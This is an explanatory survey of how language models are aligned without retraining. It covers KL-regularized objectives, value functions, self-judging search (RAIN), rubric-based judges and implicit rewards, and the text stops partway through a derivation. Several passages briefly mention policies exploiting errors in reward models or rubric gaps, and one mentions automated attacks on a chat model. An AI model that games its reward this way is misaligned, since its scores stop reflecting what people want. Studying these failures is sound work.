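# Aligning a language model without retraining it: building, comparing and applying value functions

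## Two ways to change what a language model says

A language model is a program that continues text. It takes a prompt and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After its first training, on a huge collection of human writing, a model reproduces the faults of that writing along with the knowledge in it. The people who build on it usually want answers that are more helpful, less offensive, or just shorter. Alignment means bringing a model's behavior into line with what people want.

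Developers can retrain the model, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Or they can leave the weights frozen and steer the output at the time of use, with software that separately scores the text as it grows and shifts probability toward continuations that score well. Steering is also called inference-time alignment or controlled decoding. As the goal is most commonly stated, retraining and steering aim at the same set of probabilities, which can be written down in a few lines of algebra.

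### Tokens, rewards and values

At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities along the way, as the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, part of an online textbook on training with human feedback, set out:

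$$\pi_0(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $y_t$ its $t$-th token. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, such a set of probabilities is called a policy, whether it covers the next token or whole answers. The symbol $\pi_0$ stands for the policy of the frozen model, which many papers call the base or reference model.

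A reward is a number expressing how good a finished answer is. It can come from a simple rule or a trained model. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a rule to encourage long answers: the reward was the logarithm of the answer's length divided by 1,024 tokens. For helpfulness and harmlessness, they trained a small model on people's preferences and took the reward from its output. In their set-up, the language model receives no reward until it produces the token that ends the answer.

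Steering has to act before that point, so it needs a score for a prefix, the part of the answer written so far. A value function gives this score, defined as the average reward of the finished answers when the frozen model completes the prefix many times. Suppose a correct solution to an arithmetic problem earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A half-finished calculation earns nothing yet, but its value is 0.7 if the frozen model would go on to the right result in seven continuations out of ten. It follows from the definition that the value of a prefix equals the average value of all the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the frozen model's probabilities for the added token.

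A model trained to score finished answers does not give this number when it scores an unfinished one. In the recorded talk *Alignment on the Fly*, the machine-learning researcher Furong Huang described this practice as common and "not correct". The correct alternative is to complete the answer for every candidate token and score the completion, which took 14 hours for a 500-token response. Huang's group later trained a model to score next tokens directly, which cut the time to 20 seconds. Many papers use "value function" for any score that steers a frozen model, whether or not it estimates the average.

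### Retraining

The older recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF for short. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe its usual stages. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to the same prompts, ask people which answer of each pair is better, and train a reward model on the choices. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training fits it so that the difference between two rewards predicts which answer people preferred, according to a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

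$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) was long the standard algorithm. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, lists group relative policy optimization (GRPO) among the main alternatives. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the value model that PPO trains alongside the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

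### The objective both routes share

A policy that maximized reward alone would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent. Another problem, according to Rafailov and colleagues, is that a reward model is accurate only for text like its training text, so its scores become unreliable when the policy moves far from that text.

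Both routes therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the frozen model. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The objective, for a given prompt, is then

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

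The first term is the expected reward, which is the average reward over answers drawn from $\pi$. The number $\lambda$ is the guidance strength, and a larger $\lambda$ reduces the penalty for departing from the frozen model. Most papers on retraining write $\beta$ for $1/\lambda$.

No search is necessary to find the best policy. Multiply the frozen probability of each answer by $e^{\lambda r(y)}$ and divide by the total, so that the results add up to 1:

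$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\lambda r(y)}$$

To see that nothing beats $\pi^*$, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \log Z\right]$$

Put this expression in place of $r(y)$ in the objective. The terms in $\log \pi_0(y)$ cancel, and there remains

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log Z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

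The total $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. It also follows that the $J$ of any other policy is below the maximum by that policy's KL divergence from $\pi^*$, divided by $\lambda$, as the proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) makes explicit.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the frozen model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

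Adding the same constant to every reward changes nothing, since the constant cancels in the division, so only differences between rewards matter. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. An answer to which the frozen model gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward. If the frozen model gives good answers very little probability, it takes a large $\lambda$ to make them likely. Researchers use the term "coverage" for how much probability the frozen model gives to good answers.

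DPO also follows from this algebra. The expression for $r(y)$ above contains $\log Z$, which nobody can compute for a real model because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different answers of 100 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\log Z$ cancels in that difference. The result depends only on the probabilities of the two answers under the new policy and the frozen one, so Rafailov and colleagues fit the new policy directly to the recorded preferences.

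### A worked example

The same arithmetic works for a single next token, with values in place of rewards. Suppose the frozen model allows three tokens after some prefix, and the guidance strength is 2.

| Next token | Frozen probability | Value | exp(2 × value) | Product | Steered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.733 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
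| C | 0.10 | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.605 | 0.28 |

The products add up to 2.153, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Token A was the most likely and is now second. Token C nearly triples its probability but remains the least likely of the three because its probability under the frozen model was so low. The expected value rises from 0.30 to about 0.48, and the KL divergence from the frozen model is about 0.19 nats. With $\lambda = 2$, each nat subtracts half a point, so the steered policy scores $0.48 - 0.09$, or about 0.38 when calculated before rounding, compared with 0.30 for the frozen policy.

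Always picking C would give a value of 0.9 but a divergence of 2.30 nats, the negative logarithm of 0.10. The resulting score would be about −0.25, well below that of the unchanged model. With a stronger setting, $\lambda = 10$, token C gets about 95% of the probability, the expected value rises to 0.88 and the divergence to 2.0 nats.

These divergences add up over an answer. A hundred steps like the one in the table would total roughly 19 nats. Mudgal and colleagues kept their comparisons below 10 nats, above which they saw clear signs that a policy was fitting errors in the reward. A step adds no divergence when all candidates have the same value, because the factors cancel.

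### One target, two approximations

For whole answers, $\pi^*$ is easy to write down but impossible to tabulate, so both routes use an approximation, though in different places.

Retraining changes the model's weights to bring its output distribution closer to the target $\pi^*$. By the last equation of the derivation, raising $J$ is equivalent to lowering the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also uses this equivalence to describe reinforcement learning. Each training step moves the model's next-token probabilities a little closer to the target. When training stops, the weights keep whatever progress the model has made, and the reward model is no longer needed.

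Steering leaves $\pi_0$ unchanged and approximates $\pi^*$ anew for each answer. The simplest example Korbak and colleagues give is filtering out curse words. Here $\pi^*$ is $\pi_0$ with every answer that contains a curse word removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up, so a program can sample from $\pi^*$ by drawing answers from $\pi_0$ and discarding those with curse words. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways that either route can fail. The reward may not capture what people want, which makes $\pi^*$ the wrong target, or the approximation to $\pi^*$ may be poor.

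Steering token by token adds its own approximation. The policy in the worked example is optimal for an objective that applies to one token at a time, and Mudgal and colleagues note that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole answers. Sampling exactly from the whole-answer target would require multiplying each token's probability by the average of $e^{\lambda r}$ over all the ways the frozen model might finish the answer after that token. The logarithm of that average is the soft value, from which Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) derive their steering method in *Agentic Monte Carlo*.

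The soft value differs from the plain value when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one prefix leads to a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, and another always leads to 0.5. Both have a plain value of 0.5. With $\lambda = 2$, the soft value, divided by $\lambda$ to put it on the scale of the reward, is about 0.72 for the first prefix and 0.5 for the second. Computing the soft value exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, which is intractable according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), so practical token-level methods do not match it.

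The shared target fits some current retraining less well than it fits RLHF. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for training agents (models that use tools over many steps) have no KL penalty. The developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 omit it. One reason is that such recipes often reward answers a program can check, and these rewards are harder to exploit than a reward model's. Without the penalty, the equivalence with $\pi^*$ no longer holds, though Lambert adds that training a model on its own samples still favors solutions close to the original model.

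### Reasons for taking each route

Retraining requires extra computation before the model is used. Afterwards, producing an answer takes no more computation than it did with the original model, and anyone who runs a copy of the weights gets the new behavior without installing other software. Steering doesn't train the large model, though it may train a smaller scorer. It adds computation to each answer instead, because the software has to score candidates at every token, or draw several answers and keep the best, as best-of-N does. Hwang and colleagues ran all their steering experiments on a workstation with two desktop graphics cards, whereas their reinforcement learning needed a server with eight data-center cards. But they also had the frozen model attempt each task 15 times. Huang used steering because the available hardware could train a model of at most 7 billion parameters, and the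 model Huang wanted to use had some 400 billion.

Steering is also useful when goals change or differ between people. Chittepu and colleagues observe that developers may have to repeat an expensive retraining for each application, group of users and new safety requirement. With a frozen model, developers can swap the score or adjust $\lambda$ between answers. Mudgal and colleagues found that a scorer trained for one base model worked on another without further training.

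Sometimes access determines whether retraining is possible. It requires the model's weights, or a company willing to adjust them for a customer, and that service is becoming less available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and on July 2 to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027, but their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base models.

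Restricted access to a model can also limit steering. Adjusting each next token requires the frozen model's token probabilities, and a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that requesting them returns the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Methods that only sample text and choose among the results still work. Hwang and colleagues steered GPT-5.1 this way on a simulated shopping site. They ran 15 attempts in parallel and used a scorer built on an 11-billion-parameter open model to decide partway through which to drop and which to duplicate.

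## Asking a language model to score answers

A developer can build a value function by describing a good answer in a prompt and having a language model, called the judge, score answers against that description. The judge may be a second model or the frozen model itself. The developer doesn't have to collect preferences or train a reward model, and can change the goal by editing the prompt.

### From a verdict to a number

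With a pointwise prompt, the judge model scores one answer, for instance from 1 to 9. With a pairwise prompt, it picks the better of two answers. The plain pairwise prompt in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) opens with "Please act as an impartial judge" and instructs the judge to consider as many factors as possible and give its reasoning before the verdict. A program then looks for the last A or B verdict in the output. Judges can favor an answer because of its position, so Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

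The verdict alone makes a crude score. A yes or a no cannot rank two answers that both get a yes, but the probabilities behind the word can. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the usual conversion:

$$s = \frac{q(\text{yes})}{q(\text{yes}) + q(\text{no})}$$

Here $q(\text{yes})$ is the total probability of all the tokens that mean yes at the position of the verdict, and $q(\text{no})$ is the same for no. If the yes tokens have a total probability of 0.54 and the no tokens 0.36, the score is 0.60.

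On a numerical scale, the equivalent is the mean, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. Suppose a judge assigns a 60% probability to a score of 7 for each of two answers, and the remaining 40% to a score of 8 for the first answer and 6 for the second. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6.

Wang and colleagues compared the mean score with the most likely score for four judges, on two collections of answer pairs with recorded human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the judges scored one answer at a time without giving reasons, using the mean raised accuracy on RewardBench, the larger collection, from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of Llama's gain came from the 35% of pairs in which its most likely scores were tied. Each tie counted as half right, while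 the mean picked the preferred answer in 69% of these pairs.

Asking the judge for an explanation before the score often made the results worse. When Wang and colleagues used the mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 cases with pointwise or pairwise scores. An explanation commits the judge to one line of reasoning, and the probabilities then concentrate on a single score. However, the smaller models needed the explanation when they had to name the better of two answers. All four judges date from 2024 or earlier, while current reasoning models write out their reasoning anyway. If a service doesn't provide token probabilities, a developer can ask the same question several times and average the verdicts.

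*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a problem with finer scales. Its judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored text from 0 to 100 but wrote its numbers one digit at a time. Taking the mean over the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8 without raising an error. The researchers instead had the judge write out the whole number, and accepted that the scores were round numbers.

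### RAIN: the frozen model as its own judge

A prompted judge scores whatever text it gets, and for an unfinished answer that is not yet a value in the strict sense. An early method that tried to close the gap was Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, or RAIN. Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had a frozen model judge its own text during writing and go back when the text scored badly. The steps are:

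1. The model samples several short continuations of the text so far, each a few tokens long.
2. The program picks one of these segments to explore.
3. The model reads the text up to the end of that segment and answers a multiple-choice question on whether the assistant's response is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. The program asks twice, with the labels A and B swapped, and averages.
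4. The program updates the value of every segment on the path. A segment's value is the average score of all the explored texts that begin that way. Alternatives with a similar meaning get a partial update.
5. The model samples continuations of the explored segment. The program rewinds to the starting point and repeats the search, now going deeper where the scores are good.
6. The search ends when the most-visited opening segment has a high enough value, or when it reaches its limit. The program adds that segment to the answer permanently and starts again from there.

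In step 2, the program picks the segment with the highest

$$v + c\,p\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $v$ is the segment's value so far, $p$ its probability under the frozen model, $n$ the number of visits to it and $N$ the number of visits to all the candidates together. Li and colleagues set $c$ to 2. Take a likely segment with $p = 0.7$ that the search has visited three times, each time with a verdict of harmful, and an unlikely one with $p = 0.2$ that it has not visited. The likely one gets $-1 + 0.61 = -0.39$. The unvisited one starts with a value of 0 and gets 0.69, so the search turns to it next.

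The average in step 4 resembles the value function of the previous section, but it is too favorable because the search visits promising continuations more often than the frozen model would write them. The average also includes scores of unfinished texts. The frozen model's probabilities determine which segments the search considers and which it tries early, but RAIN has no $\lambda$, so no penalty limits how far the result moves from the frozen policy.

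Li and colleagues tested RAIN on questions that tend to provoke harmful replies and used GPT-4 to judge which replies were harmful. The share of harmless replies from LLaMA 30B, a model without chat training, rose from 82% to 97%, and helpfulness did not fall. Ten human raters compared replies from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and judged 96.6% harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it. RAIN also improved LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which retraining had already aligned. Its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 69.2% to 74.1%.

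Generating text took about four times as long as usual. The obvious alternative at the time was best-of-N, in which the model generates N answers and selects the one it rates highest. With 500 answers to select from, LLaMA 30B reached 88.1%, using 500 times the computation of a single answer.

The method depends on the model's ability to judge. Li and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B's self-evaluations agreed with GPT-4 only 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 81% for the 30B model and 98% for LLaMA-2 70B. The gain for LLaMA 7B was correspondingly small, with harmless responses rising from 64.4% to 69.3%. RAIN also cut the success rate of one kind of automated attack on the chat model Vicuna 33B from 94% to 19%. However, the attackers had optimized their prompts against the model without RAIN, and Li and colleagues do not claim that RAIN would withstand attacks designed for it.

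### Scoring by rubric

RAIN's question covers one property. A request for an overall score covers everything, but then the judge has to decide what matters for the prompt at hand. A rubric spells this out as a list of pass-or-fail criteria with weights. In the form used by Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, the score of an answer $y$ is

$$s(y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, v(c_k, y)}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

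where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $c_k$, and $v(c_k, y)$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Without negative weights, this is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer passes. Some rubrics also include faults with negative weights, which lower the sum on top and leave the bottom unchanged. Tkachenko and colleagues use only positive weights: 5 for a critical criterion, 3 for a major one and 1 for a minor one.

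Take the question "My smoke alarm chirps once a minute. What should I do?" and two answers:

- Answer 1: "The battery is probably low. Put in a new one, then press the test button."
- Answer 2: "Alarms can chirp for many reasons. Please check the manual or contact the manufacturer."

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to replace the battery | 5 | pass | fail |
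| Does not suggest leaving the alarm without a battery | 5 | pass | pass |
| Tells the user to test the alarm after changing the battery | 3 | pass | fail |
| Tells the user to replace an alarm that is over ten years old | 1 | fail | fail |
| **Score** | | 13/14 = 0.93 | 5/14 = 0.36 |

If both answers are equally likely under the frozen model, steering with $\lambda = 2$ makes Answer 1 about 3.1 times as likely as Answer 2. The second criterion is weak because Answer 2 passes it by saying almost nothing. Without that criterion, Answer 1 scores 0.89 and Answer 2 scores 0, and the ratio rises to 5.9.

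Judges apply rubrics in several ways. Tkachenko and colleagues show the judge the answer and a single criterion, without the original question, and ask for YES or NO. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of question in one prompt but takes the score from the token probabilities. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the judge reads the whole rubric and gives each of $N$ answers a single score from 0 to 100, and a program then selects the answer with the highest score. This takes one call per answer, whereas judging each criterion separately takes one call per criterion for each answer.

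A good rubric can make the choice of judge almost irrelevant. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) had six inexpensive model configurations grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the judges explained 0.2%. But these rubrics contained the official answer. When the judges had neither a rubric nor the official answer, the reliability of their grades fell from 0.888 to 0.628, on a measure with a maximum of 1. Much of what people want from steering, such as tact or useful advice, has no official answer.

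A language model can also write the criteria, but a careless rubric can make its judgments less accurate than using none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to pick the better of two answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time, below chance, with rubrics it had written from the question alone.

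### How Rubricon builds a rubric

Rubricon, from October 2026, tests draft criteria on real answers. For each prompt, the program collects five answers from a stronger model and three from a weaker one. In the main experiments these were GPT-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The pipeline assumes that the stronger model's answers are usually better, and therefore that a good criterion should pass them more often. The strong–weak edge of a criterion is the difference in pass rates:

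$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of stronger answers} - \text{pass rate of weaker answers}$$

If four of the five stronger answers and one of the three weaker ones pass a criterion, its edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. A criterion that every answer passes has an edge of zero and can't help rank them.

The generating model, also GPT-5.1, writes five draft rubrics from the prompt and the stronger answers. The judge checks all eight answers against every criterion three times, and the program keeps the draft with the highest average margin.

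The generator next looks for criteria missing from the draft rubric. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers every explicit request in the prompt. It then writes deliberately bad answers that might still score well under the rubric. A reviewer, which is a separate language model call without access to the rubric, lists the defects in these answers, and the generator adds criteria for any defects the rubric doesn't cover. Finally, the generator writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion, and a reviewer looks for anything a good answer would still need.

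Pruning removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, along with any that a language model flags as easy for a weak or evasive answer to pass. The second criterion in the smoke alarm rubric would be a candidate for removal. Tkachenko and colleagues give the example of a question about a friend who has throat swelling and trouble breathing after eating peanuts. The draft rubric required that the answer not assure the user that the situation was safe to manage at home, but an answer can meet that requirement without offering anything useful. Pruning removed this criterion and several like it. For this prompt, agreement with a physician's rubric was 0.613 for the selected draft, 0.420 after the additions and 0.925 after pruning.

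Those figures are rank correlations, which are 1 when two rubrics put the answers in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The headline result uses the same measure. For each task, Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score eight new answers, each from a different model, by the generated rubric and by one that experts had written. They averaged the correlations over the tasks in each of four benchmarks, then over the benchmarks. After two rounds of adding and pruning, Rubricon reached 0.428, while the best alternative, Shen and colleagues' method, reached 0.393. That is a relative improvement of 9%, or 0.035 in absolute terms.

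Rubricon was ahead on all four benchmarks, but on three by only 0.02 to 0.03. One of those three has only 28 tasks and a standard error of 0.083, yet it counts for a quarter of the average. On a fifth benchmark, Rubricon's scores agreed with people's choices between two answers 59.8% of the time, against 59.3% for the next best method, a difference well within the error. A correlation of 0.43 with the experts' ranking is also far from perfect agreement, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics.

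In the first round, the gains came from the later steps of the pipeline. Choosing among five drafts added almost nothing, since the average draft scored 0.359 and the selected one 0.364. Using deliberately bad answers raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, the completeness check raised it to 0.395, and pruning raised it to 0.408. Pooling all the criteria from the five drafts gave 0.402, but it used 103 criteria per task, compared with 32 in the final Rubricon rubrics.

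The judge also makes errors. Across more than 3,400 judgments of single criteria, GPT-5 mini's agreement with experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a subset of 367 criteria, non-experts agreed with experts less than GPT-5 mini did (0.28 compared with 0.46).

### Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Rubricon takes its strong–weak edge from Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), a method Shen and colleagues published in February 2026. RRD is based on the idea that a criterion is too broad if many answers pass it. A language model proposes criteria after reading eight sample answers. Whenever more than two of the eight pass a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it might split "Explains the causes" into one criterion for each cause. The program discards new criteria that favor a weaker model's answers over a stronger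 model's, and those that largely repeat existing ones. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Splitting produces criteria that overlap, and two criteria that nearly always agree would count the same quality twice. To choose the weights, Shen and colleagues use an upper limit on the probability that the rubric prefers the wrong answer, which in simplified form is

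$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $\mu$ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better answer, and $\Sigma$ describes how the criteria's errors vary together. Estimating $\mu$ would require human labels. Shen and colleagues estimate only $\Sigma$, from unlabeled answers, and set $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. If three criteria have equal variance, and two of them have a correlation of 0.9 while the third is uncorrelated with both, the weights are proportional to 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The correlated pair together gets 1.45 times the weight of the third criterion, instead of twice its weight as it would under equal weighting.

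RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% without a rubric to 73.3%. Rubrics that GPT-4o wrote in a single pass after reading the sample answers achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 66.8%. RRD's accuracy fell to 60.3% when the samples came from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B instead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a larger collection of people's choices between chatbot answers, accuracy was 67.1% without a rubric, slightly lower with single-pass rubrics (64.7%), and 73.7% with RRD.

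The evidence for RRD's special weights is weaker. RRD with equal weights scored 70.0% on JudgeBench, so the special weights added 3.3 points, or about 12 of the 350 pairs. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only the method of adding up the verdicts. RRD's weights lowered accuracy by 1.0 point with one judge and raised it by 0.3 with another.

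Qian and colleagues also found that telling the generator to write criteria that distinguish good answers from bad ones barely changed how well the criteria did so. Selecting criteria by testing them on sample answers worked better, but nearly 18% of the criteria chosen this way did not fit the task. Checking the criteria's meaning first and then testing them on answers gave the best accuracy, but that was 49.9% on these difficult pairs, compared with 48.1% for criteria that went through neither step.

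People's preferences, where available, can replace the assumption about stronger and weaker models. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a language model the preferred and rejected answers and ask it for explicit rules and general principles that explain the choice. They keep only the rubrics that lead a judge to the same preference, then train a rubric writer and a judge on them. Adding a rubric step to a pair of commercial models without this training raised average accuracy from 64.9% to 71.3%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary chat from 89.6% to 79.6%.

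Most of these experiments rank answers or retrain models. For steering, the computation needed to build the rubric also matters. Rubricon's selection step alone takes about 2,500 judgments per prompt (eight answers, about 103 criteria across five drafts, three checks each). That is hard to justify for a passing question, but may be worthwhile for a task that comes up many times or for one expensive answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes such uses. One system writes a rubric for a software repository and scores candidate fixes without running the code. Another checks an agent's planned tool calls before the agent carries them out. Any gap in the rubric can then let answers score well without being good.

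### Reward functions written as code

Some goals are easier to write as a formula than to describe to a judge. The length reward in the previous section, for example, was a single formula. Language models can write such formulas, and most of the evidence for this comes from robotics, where a reward function is a short program that reads positions, angles and speeds.

Many of these systems still train a policy. NVIDIA's Eureka gives a language model the source code of a simulated environment and asks for a batch of reward functions. It uses each one to train a policy that controls a robot, then gives the language model the training results and asks for improved versions. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour et al., 2025) lists Eureka and the similar Text2Reward as methods for policy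 learning.

Language to Rewards trains nothing. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, first had GPT-4 expand a user's request into a detailed description of the motion. A second prompt turned the description into code that sets the weights $w_i$ and targets $\psi_i$ of a reward with a fixed form:

$$R = -\sum_i w_i\, \mathrm{n}_i\big(r_i(s, a, \psi_i)\big)$$

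Each $r_i$ measures how far the robot's state $s$ and action $a$ are from a target, for example its body height minus the target height, and $\mathrm{n}_i$ turns the difference into a penalty. A planner uses a physics simulator to find a sequence of actions with a high total reward, sends it to the robot, and plans again from the new state. The user sees the result immediately and can ask for a change in plain words.

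The system reliably solved 90% of 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated robot hand, compared with 50% for a version in which the language model combined ready-made movements. This kind of planning relies on a simulator to predict the effect of an action. For text, the frozen model's own continuations have to provide that prediction, as they do in RAIN.

The quality of a single reward function written by a language model is hard to predict. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka and their own system, LEARN-Opt, ten times on each of five simulated tasks. LEARN-Opt also has the language model write the measures of success, which people supply in Eureka. Each Eureka run tries 40 functions, in five generations of eight, and keeps the best. Cardenoso and Caarls then trained new controllers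 with the best function from each run, using different random seeds, and compared them with controllers trained on the simulator's original hand-written reward.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka: average run | Eureka: best run | LEARN-Opt: average run | LEARN-Opt: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
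| Opening a cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Balancing a pole, error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |

The average run did worse than the original reward on every task with both systems, even though each run had already picked its best candidate. The best of ten runs beat the original on four of the five tasks, again with both systems. Both used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, but LEARN-Opt's average was also below the original with nearly all the other models Cardenoso and Caarls tried. Giving LEARN-Opt hand-written measures of success made it more reliable on some tasks. On the ant task, the average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01, about the same as with the original reward.

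## Reading a value signal from differences between word probabilities

Judges, rubrics and reward programs all check text against a stated goal. A score can also come from two versions of a language model, one of which behaves more as people want. A program compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text, so neither version has to generate a judgment. If the better-behaved version assigns a sentence a higher probability, the sentence probably has some of the wanted quality.

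### Why a ratio of probabilities acts as a reward

The best policy for the objective that steering and retraining share multiplies each frozen probability by $e^{\lambda r}$ and rescales. The formula also works in reverse. Take a tuned model $\pi_T$ and the untuned model $\pi_U$ it started from, and define the reward of an answer as

$$\hat r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_U(y)}$$

Steering the untuned model with this reward at $\lambda = 1$ changes each probability to $\pi_U(y) \times \pi_T(y)/\pi_U(y) = \pi_T(y)$. These probabilities already add up to 1, so the result is the tuned model. The tuned model is therefore the best possible policy for $\hat r$, and researchers call $\hat r$ the tuned model's implicit reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that this holds for any fine-tuned model,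 even one that only learned to imitate example answers.

If developers trained on an explicit reward $r$ and reached the optimum, the log ratio equals $\lambda r(y) - \log Z$. Because $\log Z$ is constant for a given prompt, the log ratio ranks answers to that prompt exactly as $r$ does. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model has an equivalent in this log-ratio form.

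A reward model gives one number at the end, but the log ratio builds up token by token:

$$\log \frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_U(y)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_U(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

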